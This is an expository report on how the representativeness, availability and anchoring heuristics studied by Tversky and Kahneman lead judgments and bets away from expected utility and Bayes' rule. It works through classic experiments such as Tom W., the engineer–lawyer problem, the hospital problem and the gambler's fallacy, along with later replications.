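# Representativeness, availability and anchoring: how three judgment heuristics lead choices away from expected utility

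## What expected utility theory requires of a person's beliefs

Representativeness, availability and anchoring are three shortcuts by which people judge probabilities and quantities. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied them in the early 1970s and described all three in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (*Science*, 1974). A person who judges by representativeness goes by how closely a case resembles a category, and one who judges by availability goes by how easily examples come to mind. In anchoring, a person's estimate shifts toward a number they have already considered. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, takes a person's probabilities as one of its two inputs, so an error in those probabilities can carry through to the choice.

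The theory applies to options whose outcomes are uncertain. For each possible outcome x of an option, the person has a probability p and a utility u(x), a number that measures how much the person values that outcome. The expected utility of the option is the sum

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and a rational person chooses the option with the highest sum. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supplies a small case. Somebody believes to degree 0.8 that it is raining, and for £0.70 can buy a bet that pays £1 if it is raining and nothing if it is not. Let utility equal the net amount of money gained. Buying the bet yields £0.30 with probability 0.8 and loses £0.70 with probability 0.2, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.10. Declining has an expected utility of zero. The person should buy, and should be willing to buy at any price up to £0.80.

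### Reading beliefs off bets

An observer can also work backwards from a person's bets to their beliefs. If someone would pay at most £0.80 for the £1 bet, the observer can infer that the person believes in rain to degree 0.8. This inference is the core of the theory of subjective probability, which Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy began to develop in the 1920s. A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief in an event, and decision theorists define it by the bets the person would accept. Two people may assign different probabilities to the same event and both be rational.

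De Finetti imposed one condition, coherence, which means that a person's probabilities must agree with one another under the laws of probability. He argued that incoherent probabilities expose a person to a sure loss. Suppose that someone assigns a probability of 0.8 to rain and 0.3 to no rain. That person would pay £0.80 for a £1 bet on rain and £0.30 for a £1 bet on no rain. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the person spends £1.10 to receive £1, whatever the weather. If a person's probabilities are coherent, no set of bets priced this way guarantees a loss.

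Prices are an imperfect measure of belief, however, because they also depend on how the person values money. A cautious person might offer less than £0.80 for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, while still believing in rain to degree 0.8. In a 1954 book, the American statistician Leonard Savage avoided this problem by starting from preferences alone. Someone might be offered a choice between winning £100 if it rains and winning £100 if a certain team wins. The prize is the same, so a preference for the first bet means that the person thinks rain is more likely. To put a number on the belief, the second bet can instead pay £100 for drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, with the number of red balls varied. If the person is indifferent between the two bets when 80 balls are red, their probability of rain is 0.8.

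The method works only if preferences are orderly, in the sense defined by Savage's axioms. The first axiom listed in *Notes Savage Foundations of Statistics* is that a person can rank all available acts and ranks them transitively, so anyone who prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h. Another is the sure-thing principle, which Savage illustrated with a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and would also buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing. A further axiom requires that changing the prize not change which event a person prefers to bet on. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility with some set of coherent probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already derived utilities from preferences,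 but *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that they took the probabilities as objectively given. Savage derived utilities and probabilities together from preferences.

### Four rules

Several consequences of the theory serve as standards for judging what people actually do. The first is Bayes' rule, which governs how a person should revise a belief on new evidence. In its odds form it reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

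The prior odds come from the base rate, which is how common each possibility is before any evidence about the particular case. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, two thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and one third are another, and red and white are equally likely to be the majority. Each red ball drawn doubles the odds that red is the majority, and each white ball halves them. A sample of four red and one white therefore gives odds of 2³, or 8 to 1, while a sample of twelve red and eight white gives 2⁴, or 16 to 1. The second sample is stronger evidence even though a smaller proportion of it is red, because the odds depend only on the surplus of red over white. In this report, "rational weighting" means combining base rates and evidence in this way and then weighting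 outcomes by the resulting probabilities.

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that A and B both hold cannot exceed the probability that B holds. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, derive the rule from the inclusion of one set of possibilities in another. Adding a condition can remove possibilities but never add any. For example, two dice can total ten in three ways out of 36, and only one of those ways is a double, so "ten with a double" has probability 1/36 and "ten" has probability 3/36. The rule applies whether or not A and B are independent, and it holds in most of the theories of belief that philosophers and statisticians have proposed as alternatives to standard probability theory. People who reject Bayes' rule as a norm therefore still have reason to accept the conjunction rule.

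The same logic applies to choices between bets. One bet dominates another for the same prize if it pays whenever the other pays and also pays in some case where the other does not. A £10 bet on B therefore dominates a £10 bet on "A and B". The difference between their expected utilities is the probability of "B without A" multiplied by the utility gained from winning £10. This product cannot be negative, so the bet on "A and B" is never better, whatever coherent probabilities a person assigns.

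Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of finding out what someone prefers must give the same answer. For instance, a person who chooses gamble P over gamble Q should also be willing to pay more for P. A companion requirement is that preferences should not change with irrelevant features of how the options are described. Kahneman (2002) regards this second requirement as essential to rationality in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*. Without both kinds of invariance, there is no single preference order for Savage's axioms to apply to.

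### People as intuitive statisticians

Expected utility theory began as an account of how people should choose, but psychologists soon used it to describe how people actually choose. In *On the study of statistical intuitions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) recall that in the two decades after the Second World War, researchers based models of risky choice on expected utility and models of changing belief on Bayes' rule. Ward Edwards was the central figure, and his group at the University of Michigan tested such models in the laboratory.

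In 1967, Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach published a review under the heading "man as an intuitive statistician". Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, count 110 articles and more than 160 experiments in it. Participants in these studies had estimated averages and variances, judged correlations, assessed the chances of compound events and revised their beliefs as data came in. Peterson and Beach found the answers close enough to the correct ones to conclude that probability theory and statistics could serve as the foundation for psychological models of inference. They accepted that people made errors, but saw these as departures from a basically statistical way of thinking.

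The best-known of those errors came from Edwards's experiments with bookbags and poker chips. In a typical version there are two bags of 100 chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue and the other with 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to pick a bag, then draws twelve chips from it one at a time, replacing each. After every draw the participant states the probability that the bag is the mainly red one. After the last draw the participant learns which bag it was, and a new series begins. A single study could collect hundreds of estimates.

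People moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. Edwards called this conservatism, and *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) defines it as a smaller change from prior to posterior estimate than Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose that the twelve chips are eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the surplus of four red chips gives odds of (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. According to a summary hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, most people answered about 0.7. That is odds of 7 to 3, which a single red chip would justify.

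That case fits the rule of thumb in Edwards's 1968 summary, *Conservatism in human information processing*, that people need between two and five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should change them. Edwards attributed most of the shortfall to "misaggregation", meaning that people understood what each chip meant by itself but combined the chips badly. Phillips and Edwards had also found that the degree of conservatism did not depend on the prior probabilities and stayed constant as the data accumulated, but shrank when each chip was less informative. This regularity encouraged the belief that people followed something like Bayes' rule but revised their probabilities too little.

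### The three heuristics

Tversky had spent time in Edwards's laboratory, and when he presented this research at a seminar of Kahneman's in 1969, Kahneman doubted it. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983), a short retrospective, Tversky and Kahneman say that their collaboration began with the conversation that followed. In *Subjective Probability* (1972), they break explicitly with the older view and propose that people replace the laws of chance with heuristics. A heuristic is a simple procedure for answering a hard question about probability or quantity by answering an easier one. They state in a footnote that they use the term "subjective probability" for any estimate a person gives, without assuming that the estimates satisfy any axioms. This is an important change from Savage's usage, in which numbers that broke the axioms would not be probabilities.

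The 1974 article defines the three heuristics by the kind of question people use each one to answer. People use representativeness to judge how likely it is that an object belongs to a class, or that a process produced a given result. They go by how closely the object resembles the class, or the result resembles the process. People use availability to judge how frequent a class is or how probable an event is. They go by how easily they can think of instances, as when someone gauges the risk of heart attack in middle age by recalling cases among acquaintances. The instances may also be imaginary, such as the difficulties a new business might face. In anchoring, people estimate a number by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. The initial value may come from the wording of the problem or from an unfinished calculation. The adjustment is typically too small, so different starting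 points lead to different estimates.

These heuristics are economical and mostly effective, and Tversky and Kahneman did not present them as foolish. Large classes usually supply more examples than small ones, and members of a category usually resemble it. The heuristics are weak because resemblance and ease of recall are influenced by factors that have no bearing on probability, and are not influenced by some that do, such as base rates and sample size.

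Investigators can detect a heuristic from the errors it produces, and Tversky and Kahneman explained this method by analogy with vision. People judge the distance of an object partly by how sharp it looks. This cue has some validity, because in any one scene farther objects look less sharp. But haze blurs everything, so people overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good. An investigator who knew nothing about the visual system could infer from these errors that it uses sharpness as a cue. Accurate judgments would not reveal this, because many different procedures could produce them. Research on heuristics works the same way. The investigator supposes that people use a certain cue, constructs a problem in which the cue and the correct answer differ, and observes which one people follow. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman supported this approach by quoting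 the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who thought illusions were especially instructive about the laws of normal perception.

The method needs a standard of correctness, either a known fact or an accepted rule, and Kahneman and Tversky concede that an apparent error may only show that the participant understood the question differently from the experimenter. A heuristic also does not make error inevitable, although the early account implied that it did. Kahneman later observed that people who judge distances on a hazy day know that it is hazy and could allow for it. They seldom do, and this failure is separate from the misleading impression itself. Some critics also found the theory too vague, and the 1974 article offered no general definition of a heuristic. Kahneman and Shane Frederick supplied one in 2002, which they called attribute substitution. A person asked about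 one attribute, such as probability, assesses a related attribute that comes to mind more readily, such as resemblance, and reports that instead. Their definition covers representativeness and availability but excludes anchoring, in which a particular value of the quantity being judged becomes more prominent in the person's mind.

In Edwards's earlier experiments, participants gave too little weight to evidence relative to the prior odds. Kahneman and Tversky later reported people who gave too little weight to the prior odds, and concluded in 1972 that man "is not Bayesian at all". Lejarraga and Hertwig trace part of the conflict to a change in experimental practice. Edwards's participants watched chips come out of a bag and revised their answers repeatedly, while Kahneman and Tversky's mostly read a short description and answered once. Of the 18 tasks behind the 1974 article, all but two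 relied on description alone. The two errors can also coexist. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* reports three experiments that measured both in the same individuals. Most people tended to disregard the base rate and many were conservative, with no apparent systematic relationship between the two. Neither finding therefore refutes the other, and the claim that people in general over-react or under-react to evidence is too broad.

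### From judgments to choices

A mistaken judgment affects a choice only if the judgment comes first. Savage's system starts with a person's bets and derives probabilities from them. In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman object that this reverses the psychological order, because a person bets on team A because he believes it is more likely to win and does not infer that belief from his bets. Savage's derivation can still be valid mathematics, but if beliefs cause preferences, then whatever shapes beliefs, including a heuristic, shapes preferences too. Prospect theory holds that people may also distort probabilities they know exactly, but that concerns the decision weights they give to outcomes, not what they believe. A heuristic can lead a choice away from expected utility in three ways, which differ in how much an observer must know to detect them.

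The plainest error is a violation of dominance. If "A and B" resembles a description better than B does, a person who judges by resemblance may prefer a £10 bet on "A and B" to a £10 bet on B. This is a mistake whatever the true chances are, because no coherent probabilities could justify it. Tversky and Kahneman also argue that judgments which break the conjunction rule cannot be expected to satisfy more complicated principles that presuppose it, such as Bayes' rule and the maximization of expected utility.

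A person may instead act on beliefs that are coherent but false. In the bet on rain at £0.70, the buyer who believes in rain to degree 0.8 expects to gain £0.10 from each bet. If it rains on only half of the days that look like this one, the buyer loses an average of £0.20 per bet (0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.70 = −0.20). The buyer could go on losing money indefinitely without violating any axiom. To detect this kind of error, an observer needs evidence beyond the person's own choices, such as a record of frequencies or a chance device with known properties, and for many one-off events neither exists.

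In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman use the gambler's fallacy to argue that coherence is not enough for rationality. Someone who thinks tails becomes more likely the longer a run of heads continues could still assign entirely coherent probabilities to all the possible sequences of tosses. Yet those probabilities conflict with the same person's belief, which they almost certainly hold, that a coin has no memory. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that rational probabilities must fit a person's whole web of beliefs, and they admit that no simple formal procedure can test for this. A follower of de Finetti could reply that "the coin has no memory" is itself a statement about probabilities, so anyone who holds it along with the gambler's expectations is incoherent after all. The reply is correct, but it saves the coherence criterion only in principle, since an experimenter sees only a few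 of a person's beliefs. It also doesn't help against someone who sincerely believes that coins have memories. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* reports that physicists and forensic scientists have had a similar suspicion, that on the subjective view "anything goes".

Finally, a person's choice can change with how the question is asked. The most likely cause is anchoring, because different questions present different numbers. In one experiment from the 1974 article, a group of participants named values for 24 uncertain quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. They chose each value so that they would give odds of 9 to 1 that the true value lay on a particular side of it. A second group saw the first group's median values and stated the odds directly. They should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1. As betting odds, 9 to 1 implies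 a willingness to pay £0.90 for a £1 bet, and 3 to 1 implies only £0.75. The groups consisted of different people, so no individual contradicted himself, but an observer inferring beliefs from bets would have got a different probability from each question.

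## Representativeness: judging probability by resemblance

A person who judges by representativeness uses how well a description fits a category, or a sample fits a process, as an estimate of probability. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of Steve, whom a former neighbour describes as shy, helpful, tidy and fond of detail. Steve fits the stereotype of a librarian better than that of a farmer, so a person who judges by fit will think he is more likely to be a librarian.

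Under Bayes' rule, the probability that Steve is a librarian depends on both how well the description fits and how many librarians and farmers there are. Fit roughly corresponds to the likelihood ratio, because a description that sounds like a librarian is usually more common among librarians than among farmers. But farmers are much more numerous. Suppose there are 20 farmers for every librarian, and the description is true of librarians four times as often as of farmers. The odds are then 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, that Steve is a farmer. A person who judges only by resemblance ignores the number of farmers, because it has no effect on how much Steve resembles one.

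Judging by resemblance leaves out sample size and the reliability of the evidence for the same reason. A sample with 60% boys resembles the general population equally well whether it contains ten babies or a thousand. A glowing reference describes an equally strong candidate even if its writer barely knew the person. Kahneman and Tversky identified the heuristic by looking for these omissions, starting with sample size.

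### The law of small numbers

In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) reported a survey of research psychologists at two professional meetings. In one question, an experimenter has tested 20 people and found a statistically significant result, with z = 2.23 (z measures an effect against the variation expected by chance), and now plans to test ten more. Respondents estimated the probability that this second group, taken alone, would also give a significant result on a one-tailed test. The median answer was 0.85, and only nine of the 84 respondents answered between 0.40 and 0.60.

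A reasonable answer is about 0.48. If the true effect is exactly as large as the one observed in the first experiment, the expected z falls with the square root of the sample size, to 2.23 × √(10/20) = 1.58. This is just below the significance threshold of 1.645, so the second group's result will be significant slightly less than half the time. A well-supported theory could justify a higher estimate, and the question does describe the first result as confirming a theory. But an answer of 0.85 would require a true effect about 1.7 times as large as the one observed, and nothing in the question suggests that the first experiment underestimated the effect that much.

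Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people see a random sample as closely resembling its population, and so expect two samples from the same population to be more alike than sampling theory predicts. The law of large numbers guarantees that very large samples will closely match the population. The psychologists they questioned answered as if this were also true of small samples, a belief they called the law of small numbers.

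The same belief made respondents too harsh on replications. In another question, a doctoral student gets a surprising result from 40 animals (t = 2.70, where t is a measure similar to z). Most respondents advised repeating the study, with a median suggestion of 20 animals. They then learned that the repetition had given a weaker result in the same direction (t = 1.24). The most popular advice, from 30 respondents, was to try to explain the difference between the two groups of animals. But the difference was well within the range of chance (t = 0.53), so it probably needed no explanation.

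These beliefs affect how many subjects experimenters choose to test. Suppose a significant result adds 100 units of utility and running a small study takes away 60. A researcher who puts the chance of a significant result at 0.85 expects a net gain of 25 units and runs the study. If the chance is actually 0.48, the study has an expected loss of 12 units. As evidence that psychologists did run such studies, Tversky and Kahneman cite Jacob Cohen's 1962 review of one volume of a leading journal. Cohen calculated that its studies had, on average, a 0.48 chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

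### Samples of different sizes

Kahneman and Tversky named and defined representativeness in 1972. An event or sample is representative to the degree that it resembles its parent population in essential properties and reflects the process that produced it. If that process is random, a representative sample should also look random.

A question about families illustrates both parts. Israeli students were told that, in a survey of all families with six children in a city, 72 families had boys and girls in the exact order GBGBBG. They then estimated how many had the order BGBBBB. The two orders are about equally likely, but 75 of the 92 students thought the second was rarer, and their median estimate was 30. A sequence with five boys does not resemble a population that is half girls. The students also judged BBBGGG less likely than GBBGBG. Both sequences are half girls, but BBBGGG looks too orderly.

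To test whether people neglect sample size, Kahneman and Tversky asked separate groups about regions with 10, 100 or 1,000 births a day. Each group estimated the percentage of days on which the share of boys would fall in each of eleven ranges. The three groups gave indistinguishable answers, although the correct percentages depend heavily on the number of births. With 100 births a day, more than 60 should be boys on about 2% of days, while with 1,000 births a day, more than 600 should practically never be boys.

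Those answers are also hard to reconcile with the law of small numbers. If people think small samples closely match the population, they should expect too little variation in ten births, but they expected too much. The spread of their estimates would have been about right for five births. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found errors in both directions when they paid participants for accuracy. Participants overestimated how often short sequences of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how often large samples would come close to balance. In both sets of results, people adjust too little for sample size. Whether they expect too much or too little variation in a small sample seems to depend on the question.

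The best-known problem about sample size concerns two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Over a year, each records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. Which hospital records more such days? The probability of at least 10 boys in 15 births is about 0.15, and the probability of at least 28 in 45 is about 0.07, so the small hospital should record about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25.

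In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman reported that 21 students chose the larger hospital, 21 chose the smaller one and 53 said "about the same". These totals need correcting because they appear to combine two versions of the question. Half of the students were asked about days with *less* than 60% boys, for which the larger hospital is the right answer. In the 1972 counts for the "more than" version alone, 12 students chose the larger hospital, 10 chose the smaller one and 28 said "about the same". The conclusion still holds, because "about the same" was the most common answer to both versions.

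The students, 97 Stanford undergraduates, could earn an extra dollar for a correct answer to one randomly selected problem, so they had some incentive to think. Someone who believed the "about the same" answer would be indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if the small hospital exceeds 60% boys tomorrow and the same bet on the large hospital. The expected values are about $15 for the small hospital and $7 for the large one.

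### Measuring resemblance: the case of Tom W.

One objection to the early experiments is that "representativeness" is too loose a notion to test. Kahneman and Tversky conceded in 1972 that they had no general definition and had not measured it. They relied on cases where it seemed obvious which event was more representative. The definition they did give has two parts that can conflict, which makes it easy to explain an answer after the fact.

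One of Kahneman and Tversky's problems shows the danger. Someone distributes 20 marbles at random among five children, many times over. Will there be more results in which each child gets four, or more in which Alan gets four, Ben four, Carl five, Dan four and Ed three? The equal division best reflects the children's equal chances, and it is 1.25 times as likely as the other. But 36 of 52 students chose the unequal division, and Kahneman and Tversky explained that the equal one looks too regular to be random. A simpler possibility is that, because the question asked about "results of type I" and "type II", some students may have taken the unequal type to include any division in which one child gets five, another gets three and the rest get four. Such divisions are 16 times as common as the equal one, so the majority was right on that reading.

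Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, answered the objection by measuring resemblance directly. They wrote a sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., who is intelligent but uncreative, likes order and neat systems, writes mechanically with occasional flashes of science-fiction imagination, and has little feeling for other people. One group of 69 people, who never saw the sketch, estimated the percentage of American graduate students in each of nine fields. Another 65 people ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. In the table, ranks closer to 1 mean more similar or more likely.

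| Field | Estimated share of students (%) | Mean similarity rank | Mean likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Law | 9 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
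| Social science and social work | 17 | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Judged likelihood correlated 0.97 with similarity and −0.65 with the estimated base rates. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the base-rate group estimated that humanities and education had nearly three times as many students as computer science. Kahneman and Tversky repeated the procedure with sketches of five schoolboys. The correlation of likelihood with similarity ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, and with base rates from −0.35 to 0.62.

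This evidence answers much of the objection. The people who rated similarity made no predictions about Tom, so their ratings might not have matched the predictions, but they did. But the ratings do not prove that anyone judged probability by resemblance. A person who correctly estimated how typical the sketch was of each field, then forgot how large the fields were, would give much the same ranking. Kahneman and Tversky also did not collect ratings for the marbles or the hospitals. Later mathematical models define representativeness more exactly.

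The Tom W. study also tested whether people allow for unreliable evidence. A psychologist had supposedly based the sketch on projective tests that Tom took while still at school, in which a person interprets ambiguous material such as inkblots. The psychology students still relied on the sketch, although they estimated that predictions from such tests would identify the right field only 23% of the time, compared with 53% for predictions from students' own reports of their interests.

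For the five schoolboys, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that predictions from such sketches were right about 55% of the time and another group that they were right about 27% of the time. The second group was less confident, giving its first choices an average probability of 0.56 instead of 0.70. But its rankings were hardly closer to the base rates, with average correlations of 0.16 and 0.13. The same participants could use base rates when they knew nothing about a student, called Don. In his case the correlation was 0.74.

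Any one prediction about Tom is still hard to prove wrong. If his description is more than three times as common among computer scientists as among students of humanities and education, computer science is the better guess of the two. To show an error, Kahneman and Tversky needed a design in which this likelihood ratio did not matter.

### Engineers, lawyers and the price of a bet

Kahneman and Tversky told participants that psychologists had interviewed and tested 100 successful professionals and written a short description of each. One group of 85 people was told that the hundred consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group of 86 was told the reverse. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

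Whatever the likelihood ratio of a description, it is the same in both groups. The posterior odds in the two groups should therefore differ only by the ratio of the prior odds:

(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44

If the group with 30 engineers gives a 50% probability that the person in a description is an engineer, the group with 70 should give about 84%. The average judgments were 50% and 55%. The difference was statistically significant, so participants gave the base rate some weight, but only a little. When asked about a man drawn at random with no description, the groups correctly answered 30% and 70%.

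The instructions may have encouraged this. Participants could earn a bonus for coming close to the estimates of an expert panel, which had supposedly been highly accurate with the same descriptions. They might reasonably have inferred that the descriptions were informative. That inference is least justified for Dick, a 30-year-old man, married without children, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to contain no clue to his profession. The median judgment was 50% in both groups.

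Suppose a bet pays $100 if Dick is an engineer, and let utility equal money. The description has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that he is an engineer is the base rate. The bet is worth $70 in the group with 70 engineers and $30 in the group with 30. A person who judges the probability to be 0.5 values it at $50 in either group. In the first group, this person would refuse to buy the bet for $60 and miss an expected gain of $10. In the second group, the same person would pay $40 for it, expecting to gain $10, but the true expectation is a loss of $10.

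People who answer this way are acting on beliefs that are coherent but false. Assigning 0.5 to engineer and 0.5 to lawyer breaks no law of probability, and they have not chosen a dominated bet, as people may do in the later problem about a woman called Linda. The mistake shows only when the answer is compared with the stated number of engineers. Someone in the group with 70 engineers could defend the answer by arguing that Dick sounds like a lawyer, with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 7 for engineer against lawyer. Someone in the other group would have to argue that he sounds like an engineer, with a ratio of 7 to 3. These arguments contradict each other, but no participant had to make both.

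A person who agrees that the description is worthless can't use that defence. They should keep the 0.7 they gave for a man with no description, and moving to 0.5 would be incoherent. Kahneman and Tversky took the 50% answers as a sign that participants found the description uninformative. But participants might also have answered 50% because they had no idea, or because they thought the description fitted both professions equally well and stopped there. The experiment didn't ask them how informative they found the description, so it is stronger evidence of false belief than of incoherence.

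Kahneman and Tversky thought that people sometimes use base rates. They expected very high or low base rates to have some effect even when a description fitted a clear stereotype. They also expected people to use base rates when the outcomes were points on a scale, as when predicting which students will win a fellowship. There is no stereotype of a fellowship winner, and the proportion of winners helps define how good a student must be to win.

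### Predictions that are too extreme

When the answer is a number, neglecting the reliability of evidence leads to predictions that are too extreme. The statistical rule is simple if both the evidence and the outcome are in standard units, meaning distances from the average measured in standard deviations. The best linear prediction is then

predicted outcome = correlation × evidence

Suppose a trainee teacher gives a lesson at the 90th percentile, and the correlation between one lesson and later competence is 0.3. The lesson is 1.28 standard deviations above average, so the prediction for later competence is 0.3 times that, or 0.38 standard deviations above average, which is about the 65th percentile. The prediction is closer to average than the lesson was because some of what made the lesson good was luck or circumstance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

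Kahneman and Tversky describe a master's thesis in which Ruth Beyth tested whether people allow for the limits of their evidence when making predictions. Students in a statistics course read seven paragraphs, each about one practice lesson by a trainee teacher. Using percentiles, one group rated the quality of the lesson, another predicted the teacher's standing five years later, and a third did both. The predictions were as extreme as the evaluations, which would be justified only if one lesson perfectly predicted a teacher's future competence.

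An experiment on college grades suggests that people make less extreme predictions when the evidence does not resemble the outcome. Three groups predicted students' grade averages from the same set of percentile scores. The first group learned that the scores showed the students' standing in grades, so they only had to convert one scale to another. The second learned that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, whose results varied with mood and sleep, and the third that they came from a test of sense of humour. The standard deviation of the predictions was 0.91 for grades, 0.87 for concentration and 0.69 for humour. Participants treated an unreliable concentration score as if it were a grade, but made less extreme predictions from humour scores. Representativeness explains the difference, because concentration resembles academic ability and humour does not. Ignorance of regression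 alone would not explain why participants moderated their predictions more for humour than for concentration.

Experience did not remove the error. Officers who assessed candidates for the Israeli army knew that their assessments correlated only weakly with later performance, at about 0.2 to 0.4. Yet when they predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates in officer training, their predictions were as spread out as the actual grades, except that they predicted too few failures. With correlations that low, most of the predictions should have been close to the average.

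People who do not expect regression may also invent causes for it. Instructors at a flight school had followed psychologists' advice to praise every well-executed manoeuvre. They noticed that pilots usually did worse after an exceptionally good manoeuvre, and concluded that praise was harmful. But a pilot's best performances are partly luck, so the next attempt will usually be worse whatever the instructor says. Kahneman and Tversky put the case to graduate students in psychology, and none of them suggested regression as the cause. An instructor who acted on this false belief about praise would stop praising pilots, even after weighing the expected results correctly in every other respect.

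People also trust a prediction more when the evidence behind it is consistent, though evidence is often consistent because it is redundant. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to predict grades from pairs of aptitude tests, all equally good predictors on their own. Participants were more confident when the two tests were highly correlated, although the second test then added little information. Someone deciding how much to stake on a prediction would therefore tend to stake more when the evidence was weaker.

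### The gambler's fallacy

After a long run of red at roulette, many people believe that black is due. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people expect even a short stretch of a random sequence to show the characteristics of the whole process, including its proportions. Black seems due because it would make the stretch look more like the output of a fair wheel than another red would.

The same account implies that a person may still expect tails after HHHHTH, even though the run of heads was broken, because the sequence as a whole contains too many heads.

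In the long run, chance produces balanced proportions by diluting an imbalance, not by correcting it. If a coin comes up heads five times in a row, the expected total is 52.5 heads after 100 tosses (52.5%) and 502.5 after 1,000 (50.25%). The surplus of 2.5 heads remains, but its share of the total shrinks. In the 1971 survey paper, Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a random sample of 50 children from a population with an average IQ of 100, in which the first child tested has an IQ of 150. Nothing makes the other 49 children score below average, so the expected average for the sample is 101, although many people say 100.

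Recent experiments raise the question of whether the fallacy is always an error of belief. Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025) ran five experiments, each with 150 participants who watched 18 sequences of coloured balls. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues report in *Replication Report* that Xiang and colleagues found strong evidence of the fallacy when participants predicted the next outcome, but not when they stated probabilities. This is a problem for the local-resemblance explanation, which concerns beliefs. If two colours are equally likely, a person loses nothing by naming the one that seems due, so the prediction need not reveal a false belief. But the participants whom Benjamin and colleagues paid for accuracy did misjudge the probability of balanced sequences, so the bias is not confined to predictions.

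Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook studied a daily lottery in Maryland in which players bet their own money on a three-digit number. The amount bet on a number fell sharply just after it won and took several months to recover. Every number had the same chance of winning and the same fixed prize, so avoiding recent winners cost the players nothing.

Avoiding recent winning numbers did cost players money in New Jersey, where winners shared a pool and unpopular numbers therefore paid more. Dek Terrell found that numbers that won again within a week paid about a third more than numbers that had not won for at least eight weeks, so these players were avoiding the bets with the highest expected value. Only a few draws were such quick repeats, but the direction of the difference fits the Maryland evidence.

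In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue looked for the same pattern in professional decisions. A judge who has just granted asylum may expect the next applicant to have a weaker case, and this expectation can tip the decision when the evidence is ambiguous. In their data, American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one. Loan officers in an experiment in India, who reviewed real past applications, showed an effect of up to 8 percentage points when their pay did not depend on accuracy, and a weaker effect when they had stronger incentives to be right.

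The baseball data gave the clearest measure of error, because cameras record where each pitch crosses the plate. Umpires were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had called the previous one a strike, even after the researchers controlled for the current pitch's location. The effect was larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the correct call is least obvious.

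A judge might instead compare each case with the last one, so that an average case looks weak after a strong one, or might try to keep to a quota. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue tested these alternatives and concluded that the gambler's fallacy best explained the results across the three settings. But they had to infer the judges' beliefs from their decisions, so the evidence that local resemblance is the cause still comes mainly from the laboratory work.

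### Replications

The 1972 results have held up well. A pre-registered study, the first direct replication of the 1972 paper, tested nine of its problems on 623 people recruited online and reproduced the original finding for eight. This makes it unlikely that the errors were due to chance or limited to Israeli students in the early 1970s. The replication does not settle why people make these errors. For example, the original participants may have misread the marble problem, and people who misread it the same way today would give the same answers.

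For the other two papers, researchers have used registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before its authors collect any data. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers”?*, recommended a plan to repeat and extend the 1971 survey. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, recommended a plan by Chan and Feldman to repeat all seven studies in the 1973 paper with a target of 800 online participants. Acceptance at this stage is a judgment of the method and is not evidence for any result.

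The 1973 studies need such a test more than the 1972 problems did. The reviewer Naseem Dillman-Hasso noted that earlier attempts to repeat the Tom W. and engineer–lawyer studies had produced inconsistent results. Dillman-Hasso also objected to giving every participant all seven studies, because practice might reduce the errors, and pointed out that online participants have often taken part in many such studies. In one of Dillman-Hasso's own samples, the median participant had already completed 1,719 studies. Another reviewer, Peter White, proposed a simple check, a separate analysis of the first study each participant saw.

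## The conjunction fallacy and the choice of dominated bets

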